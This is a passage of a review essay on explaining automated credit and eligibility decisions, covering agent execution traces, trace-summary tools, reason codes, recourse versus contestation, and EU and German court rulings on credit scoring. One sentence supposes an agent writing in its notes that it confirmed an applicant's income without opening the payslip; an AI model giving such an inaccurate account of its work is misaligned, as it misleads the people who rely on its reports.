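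*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares traces with feature attributions. The researchers first applied attribution methods to models that sort job adverts into IT and non-IT. After slight changes to the inputs, the rankings of important words stayed similar for a simple statistical model (a correlation of 0.86) but less so for a small neural network (0.61). Attributions for single predictions were therefore reasonably stable, but mainly for the simple model, which least needed explaining.

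They then studied language-model agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web tasks. Another language model, GPT-5, read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded. It marked six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the current state. In the bank's system, losing track might mean that the third agent kept using €24,000 after the document agent had sent a correction.

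Losing track was the clearest warning sign in the airline tasks. GPT-5 found it in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the rest. (The paper reports 28 successful airline runs in one place, but its percentages elsewhere imply 31.) Incorrect tool calls, however, were more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), so an applicant who finds a real error in her trace cannot assume that it caused the refusal.

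To test attribution methods on the same runs, the researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no marks, one for each kind of fault. They trained a simple model to predict success from the marks and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked whether the agent followed the user's intent as the most important factor, and whether it kept track of the state as the second. This ranking is useful for understanding the agent in general, but it couldn't show where a particular run had gone wrong, because the marks don't record the steps in a run.

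Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that explanations of agents need to come from traces. Their reasoning is sound, since a method can't locate a failure in a sequence it isn't given. Their evidence that trace-based checks locate failures correctly is weaker. They didn't compare GPT-5's marks with known errors or have people use the results, and each run involved only one agent.

### Turning the record into an explanation

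A raw trace is a poor thing to send a customer. Some traces are so long that, together with the instructions, they exceed 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, developed a way to condense them for end users. A language model first splits the agent's goal into separate requirements, one of which for a loan might be to confirm the applicant's income. At each step of the trace, it then proposes answers to three questions about each requirement:

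- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
- whether the agent's own notes or tool requests contain evidence for it
- whether anything a tool returned contains evidence for it

Every "yes" has to cite a specific place in the trace, and an ordinary program discards those that cite nothing suitable. The three answers can combine in eight ways, and each combination has a label. These are five of them, applied to the applicant's income:

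| Agent proceeds as if it had confirmed her income | Evidence in its own notes | Evidence from a tool | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |

The labels for all the steps make up a structured report. Finally, the language model uses only this report to write a short account in ordinary language.

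To test the reports' accuracy, a human annotator wrote reference versions for 32 traces of agents that answered questions with tools such as web search. The scoring was strict, because a single wrong detail made an entry count as wrong. The method's reports matched 81.6% of the reference entries, compared with 6.1% when the researchers simply asked the same language model to fill in such a report from the trace.

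The written accounts also differed in quality. The human annotator was satisfied with 97% of the accounts from the full method, but with only 22% of those the language model wrote directly from the trace. A second language model, acting as judge, approved of 91% and 83% respectively, so it missed most of a difference that was obvious to the annotator. This is a reason for caution about Chaduvula and colleagues' results, which relied on a language model's judgements throughout.

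These accounts are faithful to the trace, but not necessarily to whatever drove the agent. The method counts "self grounded" as a case where behaviour and evidence agree. So if an agent never opens the payslip but writes in its notes that it has confirmed her income, the report could accept the note as evidence. This is a weakness because language models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced them. The method also doesn't check whether a tool's answer is true, so a wrong figure from a credit bureau would still count as external evidence.

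Vineis and colleagues know of no earlier framework for explaining such agents to end users. However, they didn't test their own framework on end users, so it's unclear whether a customer would understand the explanations that satisfied the annotator.

### Summaries in layers

Another approach is to let people choose the level of detail. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the behaviour of a multi-agent system into three layers: the overall plan, the actions within it, and the individual operations that agents carried out. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels for an agent that analyses data. A slider takes the reader from the title of each stage to a short summary, a list of sub-steps, the detailed actions and finally the raw record.

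Two other tools show the process as a diagram. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) turns logs into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools, with a language model's evaluation of each result. Trace2Flow, presented in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), converts a finished run into a graph of connected steps that the user can inspect, edit and run again.

| Tool | Participants | Compared with | Result |
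|---|---|---|---|
| XAGEN (Wang and colleagues) | 8 people from the researchers' own organisation, with varied experience of AI | Raw logs and a commercial dashboard | Higher ratings, no test of understanding |
| DiLLS (Sheng and colleagues) | 12 developers of multi-agent systems | A basic log of operations | 3.67 failures found per person, against 2.25 |
| MUSE (Chen and colleagues) | 15 people from various academic fields, 9 of them novices | Raw logs, and a three-layer version modelled on DiLLS | 9 of 10 tasks completed with either layered version, 5 of 10 with raw logs |
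| Trace2Flow (Wu and colleagues) | 20 people who use AI agents at least weekly | The chat interface without the graph | Better understanding and detection of errors |

All four results favour organised summaries over raw records, but the studies are small and each has a weakness. Nobody knew how many failures the runs in the DiLLS study contained, so some of the additional ones that developers reported may not have been failures. Three developers examined each run with each tool, and all three agreed on 58% of the reported failures with DiLLS and 20% with the basic log. DiLLS may have made the real failures easier to see. But it also labels steps as completed or failed, which could have led developers to report the same failures even where the labels were wrong.

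Each group in the MUSE study had only five people, who attempted two tasks each. Both layered versions also showed warnings about suspicious steps, which the raw logs lacked, so the warnings may have helped as much as the layers. The study measured success by whether people got the agent to produce a working analysis without mistakes, which doesn't require understanding everything the agent did.

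The difference between the two layered versions may be more relevant to lay people. The version modelled on DiLLS described what the agent did, while MUSE described the stages of the analysis, such as cleaning the data. Participants who used MUSE found the workflow significantly easier to understand, although their success rate was no higher. One novice, who worked in botany and plant pathology, found the high-level summaries in the DiLLS-based version helpful but the lower layers "too cryptic". For a bank's customer, "we compared your payslip with your application" is probably a better description of the same step than "the document agent called the extraction tool".

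The five MUSE users also kept changing the level of detail. They moved the slider 162 times, often after a warning or when a new step had finished. This suggests that there may be no single right amount of detail for a process with many steps. A reader may want one sentence about most steps and the full record of the one that looks wrong.

The Trace2Flow study came closest to an automated decision about a person. In one task, an agent screened three CVs for a software job after being told that candidates should be based in Europe, and it treated a fictional place as European. Participants watched a replay of the run and judged whether the agent had done the job properly. The graph encouraged them to look at the process as well as the final output, but they succeeded mainly when they cross-checked several sources of evidence. A rejected candidate would rarely have those other sources. The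 participants were also in the recruiter's position rather than the applicant's, checking work they had supposedly delegated.

### What builders think users need

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own work. Eight had technical roles, and five had jobs such as product management and design. Several said that developers need logs of what each agent did and what information it had at the time, while users are better off with a summary of how the system works and a clear statement of what it can't do. One interviewee thought it was too early to offer users much transparency at all.

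This division makes sense for a user who wants to know whether a tool is reliable, but it suits the refused applicant less well. If the document agent misread her income, a general summary won't help her. She needs only the line in the developers' log that shows the figure of €24,000 and the document it came from. Which details she needs from the log depends on what she wants to do, whether or not she has technical training.

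The "catch-22" of the title concerns timing. One interviewee said that companies first want proof that a multi-agent system works and only later ask for transparency, although they can't rely on the system in the long run without it. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. That could be too late for the applicant, because if the bank didn't record the agents' messages when it refused her, no method that works from traces can reconstruct them.

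The interviewees were mostly thinking of users who run such systems. Research with end users has the same focus. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) tested its list of design considerations with 20 people, who asked a mock agent, played by a researcher, to book holiday homes or buy things for them. They could instruct and correct it. Unlike these participants, an applicant refused by a bank didn't choose the bank's agents and can't direct them.

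None of the studies reported here tested lay people on an explanation of a multi-agent decision that affected them, so there is no good evidence on how much detail such people need. The closest results come from students, developers and regular users of AI agents, who could probably handle more detail than most bank customers but had less reason to study it.

Even with a complete, readable trace, an applicant would know only what happened in one run. Someone would have to correct the misread income and rerun the agents to find out whether the error led to her rejection, and change the order of the messages to find out whether that mattered. This seems technically feasible, since Trace2Flow already lets people edit a step in the reconstructed process and rerun it. But one rerun might not be enough, because language-model agents can act differently each time, even on identical data.

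## Whether explanations help people change or challenge a decision

The refused applicant could accept that she is a poor risk for now and ask what to change before she reapplies, which is recourse. Or she could insist that she would have repaid the €10,000 and demand that the bank reconsider, which is contestation. According to Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, both the facts and the decision change in recourse, while in contestation the facts stay the same and the decision has to change to fit them.

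An explanation can help someone challenge a decision (contestation) without helping them get a different one (recourse). If a woman learns that the bank would have approved her if she were a man, she has strong grounds for a complaint but nothing she can change to get approved. The bank also has more reason to help with recourse, which may bring it a reliable customer, than with contestation, which may expose a mistake.

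### Reason codes

For about half a century, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the notices they send. Each lists the principal reasons, in practice no more than four, in standard phrases known as reason codes, such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The notice doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even if the problem was that she had moved too recently.

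Official guidance suggests two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and list the factors on which she falls furthest short. Neither method identifies the change that would get her over the threshold. As Barocas and colleagues point out, the factors that counted most heavily against her may be the hardest to fix.

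Anyone who uses reason codes as advice also has to assume that one factor can change while the rest stay the same. As with counterfactuals, this assumption fails if an applicant takes a better-paid job and her length of employment starts again from zero. If the notice mentioned only income, she has no reason to think that changing jobs is risky. Barocas and colleagues add that the assumption can also make the target look too high. If she stays in her job and waits for a raise, her income and length of employment both improve, so she may need a smaller raise than the explanation implied. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) similarly object that counterfactuals show people where they need to get to, but not how to get there.

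Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often such lists name factors that cannot help. They trained models on three public lending datasets and gave each refused person the four features with the largest SHAP or LIME values, since lenders commonly choose their reasons this way. For each feature j, they then worked out every value that the person could conceivably reach and calculated

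$$\mu_j=\frac{\text{reachable values of feature } j \text{ that lead to approval}}{\text{all reachable values of feature } j}$$

In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model approves her if she cuts her loans to two or to none, but not if she cuts them to one, so loans score 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she can't change it.

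These are the results for refused applicants when the model was XGBoost:

| Dataset | Could succeed by changing one feature | Only by changing several | No way to succeed | None of SHAP's four features works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (FICO) | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% | 82.3% |
| German credit | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 99.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 43.3% |

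The poor results in the last column aren't all due to SHAP. In the home-equity data, about three quarters of refused applicants had no single feature that would get them approved if changed, so no list could have passed this test for them. The German data are stronger evidence against SHAP, because 68.2% of people did have such a feature and SHAP's list included one for only 0.9%. People can't change most of the features in that dataset. Leaving those out improved the lists, but two thirds of them still contained no feature that would work alone.

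Naming a feature that could get someone approved may still be poor advice if the notice doesn't say which way to change it and by how much. One person in Give Me Some Credit was using 99% of her available credit. Cutting this to 66% would have got her approved, but cutting it to 55% would not. Another person earned 4,100 a month, and changing that income would have led to approval only if it fell by at least 581. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a lender's model would reward people for earning less. Lenders can train a model so that higher income never counts against an applicant, so this case may not be typical of the models they use.

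Cheon and colleagues propose listing only features that could change the decision on their own. People who need to change several things at once would get a warning. People with no way to succeed would get no explanation, and the lender would alert its developers or a regulator. This prevents false hope, but it is bad for people who want to contest a decision, because someone whose age decided her case would receive no explanation.

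*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) reports that in user studies by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), reason codes helped people obtain recourse as often as counterfactuals did. But each denial in those studies had only one reason, so nobody could fix the listed reason and then be denied for another.

### True reasons that give bad advice

Arunkumar V examined what happens when a denial has several reasons and a language model writes the explanation. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets over the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model, generated an explanation that cited the family's excess assets. The explanation is true and refers to the right regulation, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will deny it again because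 of the home.

The study calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without changing what the person is asking for. Let Δ be the set of cited facts that the person may change, and let a reason R be any smallest set of facts that guarantees the denial by itself. Then

$$\text{the explanation is recourse-valid}\iff \Delta\cap R\neq\varnothing\ \text{ for every reason } R$$

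The explanation has to cite at least one fact from every reason. In the rules for food assistance, for example, studying at least half-time without qualifying for an exemption is one reason made up of two facts, and changing either fact removes that reason. If two reasons have no fact in common, citing facts from only one is never enough, because the other still applies.

The same thing can happen with the two lending models f and g. Model f requires both a stable income and low debt, so an applicant with an unstable income and high debt has two reasons for refusal. An explanation that mentions only his debts is true, but paying them off won't get him the loan under f, though it would under g.

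Arunkumar V turned seven real sets of rules into programs that give exact decisions. Four control access to documents or software, and three decide who is eligible for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, acting on any one reason alone would not have changed the decision in 95% to 100% of denials that had two or more reasons. The exception was a set of rules whose reasons shared a fact.

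Twenty language models then explained 210 denials chosen because they had several reasons, and the smaller models also explained 210 denials with one reason. Each model saw the rules, the request and the decision, and wrote two to four sentences for an audit log. The study scored 141,750 explanations across all conditions. Another language model identified the facts each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. In a sample of 200 explanations, the verdicts matched those based on a person's reading 95% of the time.

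The table shows the share of explanations that were recourse-valid.

| Models | Two reasons | Three reasons | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 59% | 33% | 12% |
| 4 open models with reasoning switched on | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 99% | 98% | 84% |

The best models therefore rarely failed unless a denial had many reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 99% of all denials with several reasons. However, an agency might well use a small model to save money, and the worst small model tested, Gemma-3-12B, succeeded on only 23%.

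Checking whether the cited reasons were true did not reliably reveal the failures. The study measured each check by how often it ranked a working explanation above a failing one, where guessing gives 0.50. When there was one reason, a check for a true reason scored 0.93 on the small models' explanations. When there were several, it scored 0.49 across all the models. Language models acting as judges rated the reasons as correct in 84% to 89% of explanations, including many that would have left the person denied. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, one judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.97. An agency that tests its letters only for accuracy would miss a problem that it could find by also testing whether acting on them would work.

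Asking for every rule that caused the denial raised scores by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. Asking three small models what the person should change made almost no difference. The most reliable remedy for those three was a program that calculated all the reasons and gave the model the list, which raised the average to 95%.

A recourse-valid explanation only has to cite the right facts, so it may not contain usable advice. Arunkumar V therefore also applied the changes that the explanations proposed. When 13 models wrote directly to the person, following the advice as written worked for 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model. The models were asked only why the request had failed, so some explanations may have given no advice.

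Between 45% and 86% of the benefit denials with several reasons could not be reversed if facts such as citizenship stayed fixed. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't show how common such cases are among real applicants. The study also involved no human readers, and its rules differ from a bank's score, in which a high income can sometimes make up for high debts. But Cheon and colleagues found that many people refused by a credit model also have to change several things at once.

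### Whether the decision was wrong

An applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs evidence that the bank made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations don't provide it, even when a reader can use common sense to spot something odd. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved someone identical to her except for €10 more income a month. She may reasonably think that two people so similar should get the same decision. If she is right, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the other person's approval rather than her refusal.

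LIME gives even weaker evidence. If it indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, the model has probably got something wrong about cases like hers, but its score for her may still be correct. An anchor rule that clashes with common sense likewise shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases. Nearly every model makes some errors, so the bank could admit to one and still refuse her. Common sense can also be mistaken. For example, a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, even though the distinction may seem arbitrary.

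Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think should lead a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, varying only choices that it has no reason to prefer, such as the random numbers used in training. If 60 of them refuse her and 40 approve her, either the 60 or the 40 are wrong about what her data justify. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general, this minimum is

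$$\theta=\min(\text{share of models that approve her},\ \text{share that refuse her})$$

This is good evidence that the refusal was partly luck. But 60 of the 100 models still reject her application, so it seems a better reason to have a person review her case than to give her the loan.

Wrong data, such as a misrecorded income, are a clearer case. Once she proves the right figure, the bank only has to rerun the model. If the result is an approval, the bank could defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. The last kind is evidence that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better job. A person deciding her case would take the contract into account, but none of the bank's models include it, so she would have to argue that it makes repayment likely enough.

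She could use all of this evidence without knowing how the model weighs her income against her debts. She needs her recorded data, the chance to test different inputs, the result from the alternative models and a way to submit new facts. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that providing these could be expensive for the bank and expose its secrets. They also deliberately leave out discrimination, where explanations of the model are most useful.

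### When a counterfactual is grounds for review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use a lower standard. They consider information enough to contest a decision if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review, even if it doesn't justify overturning the decision. This explains much of the difference between their conclusions and those of Freiesleben and colleagues.

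Some counterfactuals meet the lower standard. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved her had only her race been different may need no other evidence to demand a review. It doesn't matter whether race was the main reason or whether a smaller change to her income would also have worked.

Knowing what would have changed a decision is not always enough to challenge it. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. To challenge a rejection, he would have needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, and also to show that his illness explained the result and had little bearing on the job.

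The counterfactuals that help with a complaint usually concern things people can't change, so a program that looks for changes people can make will skip them. The company can also choose which counterfactuals to reveal, a practice that Huang and Grote, following earlier authors, call explanation hacking. Even an honest company would have to check combinations of traits, because a model might still reject a Black woman if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With five yes-or-no traits, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

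Counterfactuals are also an unreliable way to find wrong data. If a bank tells a customer that it would have approved her with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, and her ratio is already below it, she will notice the mistake. But the bank might give her a counterfactual about something else. Huang and Grote conclude, much as Freiesleben and colleagues do, that letting her check the record is simpler.

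Huang and Grote propose letting people choose a limited number of changes to test, with help from a case worker. The limit is necessary because the results of many tests could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. The case worker would help people choose which changes to test, since they may not know which facts about themselves matter. The proposal is sensible, and people in Cheng and colleagues' admissions experiment did learn a good deal by editing profiles. But it would cost far more than an automatic letter, and Huang and Grote did not test it.

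### Justification instead of explanation

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that a refused customer shouldn't have to deal with technical explanations. SHAP values and model weights were designed for developers, and in Górski's earlier research even lawyers didn't know how to interpret such output. Górski calls sending it to consumers a regulatory fiction, because the company formally complies while the customer learns nothing she can use.

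The alternative rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the ruling, but doesn't have to report what happened in their brain during the trial. A judge who relies on an expert's report can't simply write that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard, by explaining which data it used, why those data are relevant and how they led to the refusal under its rules and the law.

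A letter like this could include the bank's reason for its threshold, and it would give the applicant an argument to dispute. There is no obvious reply to a figure like "−0.06", but an applicant who is told that her job is insecure can reply that she has a permanent contract.

However, someone can write a justification without regard to what the model did. If the network refused the applicant because of a proxy for her neighbourhood, a bank employee could still write a persuasive letter citing her debts. Górski accepts that language models could produce "seemingly convincing" justifications. Górski suggests giving the models the output of technical explanation methods and adding a layer of logical rules, so even this proposal relies on technical explanations.

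Arunkumar V's study suggests that explanations are less often recourse-valid when the writer doesn't know how the decision was made. Gemma-4-31B gave recourse-valid explanations for 97% of denials with several reasons when it could read the rules, but for 58% when it saw only the request and the decision. For public housing, the figure fell from 100% to 15%.

Technical explanations can mislead too. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) cites research showing that explanations can make unfair models look fair. But a technical explanation at least makes a claim about the model that someone can check. The comparison with judges also overlooks that an appeal court can examine a judge's reasons and overturn the ruling if they are unsound, whereas the applicant's score stays at 0.61 even if she refutes everything in the bank's letter.

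A justification would be more useful if the bank were held to it. If the letter gives the applicant's debts as the reason for refusal, the bank should say what level of debt it would accept, and the model should approve her at that level with everything else unchanged. If it doesn't, the stated reason is either false or only one of several, and the bank should correct the letter before she acts on it.

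### How much detail each purpose needs

Recourse and contestation require such different information that a single short list of factors is unlikely to serve both.

| What the applicant wants to do | What she needs to know | How precisely |
|---|---|---|
| Get the loan next time | Every change she has to make together, and what she must keep the same | The direction and amount of each change |
| Correct an error | All the data the bank used about her | The exact recorded values |
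| Show that a forbidden trait mattered | What happens if that trait changes, alone or with others | Only whether the decision changes |
| Show that the decision was partly luck | How many equally good models would have approved her | One percentage |
| Add new evidence | Which facts the bank considered, and why they matter | A plain description |

The number of factors an applicant needs for recourse depends on the case. One is enough if changing it would get the applicant approved, but four may be too few. In Arunkumar V's denials with four or more reasons, the smallest successful change involved 4.5 facts on average, although the American guidance advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. Leaving out a needed fact to keep the letter short could waste months of the applicant's effort. If no realistic change would work, the applicant should be told so in the letter.

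Challenging a decision can require more information, but most of it is easier to understand. An applicant may have to check a list of twenty recorded facts, but she knows better than anyone whether they are true. Discrimination is harder to show, because she has to know what to test and the bank has to let her test it. European law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but that right is of little use to someone who can see only the reasons the bank selected.

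## What courts and regulators have required

An applicant who gets only the reasons a bank has selected can go to court to demand more. In the European Union, she would rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, she may give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the regulation doesn't specify how much, so judges have had to decide.

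Rulings by courts and regulators show what a company has to disclose and what judges consider intelligible, but not what customers understand. A court reads an explanation itself or asks an expert, and doesn't test it on lay people.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The central ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

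Even if that was true, it explained almost nothing. Suppose an agency gives each person a value between 0 and 1 for age, address and sex, and weights the three equally to get an average score. One customer gets 0.6 for each. Another gets 0.9 for age, 0.9 for sex and 0 for her address. Both score 0.6, but only the second has reason to complain about how the agency treats her neighbourhood.

In 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the explanation was insufficient. The agency disclosed nothing further, and the city authorities responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had already done enough. CK sued again, so a court in Vienna had to determine exactly what the agency owed her. It appointed an expert, who thought she should get at least:

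- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the rest.

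This would explain a simple points table very well. If everyone aged 25 to 34 gets the same value, a 33-year-old can see that her next birthday won't affect her score but the one after might. CK could have recalculated her own score and worked out her neighbour's. For the bank's neural network, however, the "formula" would include 5,569 weights and there might be no intervals to report, so the loan applicant would again have a printout she can't use.

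The Court of Justice held that a person has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It did not adopt the list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard by itself, but a company can't avoid explaining its system by citing its complexity.

The judges settled on this level of detail partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English text says "meaningful", the Dutch word is closer to "useful", the Romanian to "relevant" and the Spanish to "important", while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated all these meanings as complementary. It also relied on the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest a decision once they understand the reasons for it. The other main source it relied on was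 a set of official guidelines, and it cited no research on readers.

That research suggests the Court was right about neural networks but could be too pessimistic about simpler models. Cheng and colleagues' participants learned something from a chart of all the weights in an algorithm with fifteen attributes. The Court ruled out only the "mere communication" of a "complex" formula, so a bank with a three-rule model could probably still send customers the rules with a sentence or two of commentary.

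The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful, and CK's case shows why this is needed. The information the agency gave her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment that led to the refusal apparently indicated the opposite. Even an accurate explanation of the score she saw could therefore have been useless. The Court held that, if the two results did differ, the agency also had to explain the difference.

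However, the Court did not require explanations to be detailed enough for the customer to check them herself, as the Viennese judges had suggested. They thought the right would be meaningless unless CK could verify what the agency told her, since any company could otherwise give false information.

### How a change in the data would have altered the result

The Court gave one example of a sufficient explanation in paragraph 62, where it suggested that the Viennese court could accept information about "the extent to which a variation" in CK's personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed eight years earlier.

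Telling applicants the extent to which a variation in their data would have changed the result is optional, and the wording leaves a good deal open. The word "extent" arguably requires an amount, so "with a higher income" would be too vague and "with €200 more a month" might be enough. But a bank could satisfy the wording with a single change that would have reversed the refusal, or with a curve showing the score at every income, which would tell the applicant much more. The bank would also choose which variation to report, so it could leave out one that pointed to discrimination.

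A SHAP chart doesn't show how a different income would have changed the applicant's score, so it fits the ruling's example poorly. The ruling doesn't exclude such charts, but a bank that sends one can't rely on paragraph 62.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, describes the duty slightly more broadly than the English text of the judgment. The judgment says the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the press release adds that she must be able to understand "how they have been used". The broader version seems closer to what the judges meant, since a list of data alone would hardly explain a procedure.

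A separate part of Article 15 gives people access to their personal data, which lets them check it for errors. A bank therefore can't send an applicant a counterfactual explanation instead of her data. However the bank explains its model, she is entitled to see the income figure it used, so she can tell whether it was recorded wrongly.

### Trade secrets before a judge

Dun & Bradstreet had argued from the start that its method was a trade secret. Austria's data protection act generally denied people access if disclosure would endanger a company's secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal data about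 other people.

The customer may end up receiving all of the information or only part of it, but the company can't refuse to tell her anything. The Viennese judges had looked to the EU's trade secrets directive for ways to protect the information in the meantime. In disputes over stolen secrets, that directive lets courts restrict documents and hearings to a small group of people and publish the judgment with passages removed.

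Someone independent of the bank may therefore get to see the model and could notice that the bank's explanation doesn't match it, which the loan applicant can't do herself. But the Court asked authorities and judges to balance interests, a much narrower task than testing a model. A judge can't interpret a network's weights any better than the applicant can, and the Viennese court needed an expert just to say what a proper disclosure would contain.

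### When a credit score counts as a decision

These requirements apply only if a computer has made a decision about someone, and credit agencies long maintained that they made no decisions. Beata Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) describes what happened to people in Germany who were turned down for a loan, a phone contract or a flat. The bank referred them to SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision.

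One woman complained to the data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse that she still couldn't understand how her score had been calculated. According to the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, the commissioner thought SCHUFA had explained enough and declined to act. She went to court, and the case reached the Court of Justice. In December 2023, the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score is decisive for whether someone gets a contract, according to the consumer federation vzbv (2026). The agency then owes the customer an explanation, even if another company sent the refusal.

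This closed an important gap, because the bank may know no more about a purchased score than its customer does. But to get an explanation from SCHUFA, a customer now had to show that the score had been decisive, and the bank held the evidence.

### The four SCHUFA judgments of 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this problem on 21 October 2026 in four cases (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). Customers must still prove that the score was decisive, but the court made this easier. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), a customer initially needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a company the score and that an unfavourable decision followed soon afterwards. Courts will then presume that the score was the reason. The judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

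The four claimants had already received a fair amount of information. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each of them a letter with their stored data and a table of the scores it had passed on in the past year. For each score, the table gave the value, a rating level, the probability that the person would pay, and a risk rating for each type of data. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, lists these types:

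- general data, such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses
- past payment defaults
- credit activity in the previous year, such as applications for credit cards
- use of credit, such as the total amount borrowed
- length of credit history
- address data, in some cases

Schebitz (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that the claimants wanted insight into the method. A customer could learn from the letter that her recent credit activity counted as a high risk and her payment record as a low one, but not how SCHUFA had arrived at either rating or whether one bad rating outweighed all the good ones.

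The Federal Court of Justice agreed that these letters are not enough for someone who has a right to an explanation. According to Rijo's report on the written judgments, SCHUFA must then explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It can't refuse just by claiming that the method is a business secret.

The federal judges nevertheless set aside the judgments the claimants had won in Dresden a year earlier, because the higher regional court there had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more without first establishing that each score had been decisive. They also found two of the claimants' requests too vague and doubted that the right covers the "base score", a percentage that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. That doubt seems consistent with the 2023 ruling, because a score that no bank receives can't determine a bank's decision.

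The federal judges sent the cases back to the court in Dresden. After the claimants have had a chance to reword their requests, that court must examine whether each score was decisive. It must also settle who pays the claimants' lawyers. The federal judges also left the Dresden court to decide how detailed SCHUFA's explanation of a decisive score has to be, which is the most important question for other customers.

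So far, German law requires an explanation by type of data, which is fairly coarse. Blasek (2025), in slides for a German law conference, wrote that SCHUFA's six industry scores use more than 250 criteria. Half a dozen types are far easier to read, and one number for a group of related facts can be more reliable than a separate number for each. But a customer who reads "credit activity" can't tell whether her problem was one credit card application or five.

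The Court of Justice suggested telling people how changes in their data would have affected the result, while the German judges concentrated on ratings and weights. The experiment on university admissions gives some reason to prefer the Court of Justice's approach, because participants learned more from editing cases than from a chart of the weights. However, a letter describing one or two such changes would teach people less than free experimentation did.

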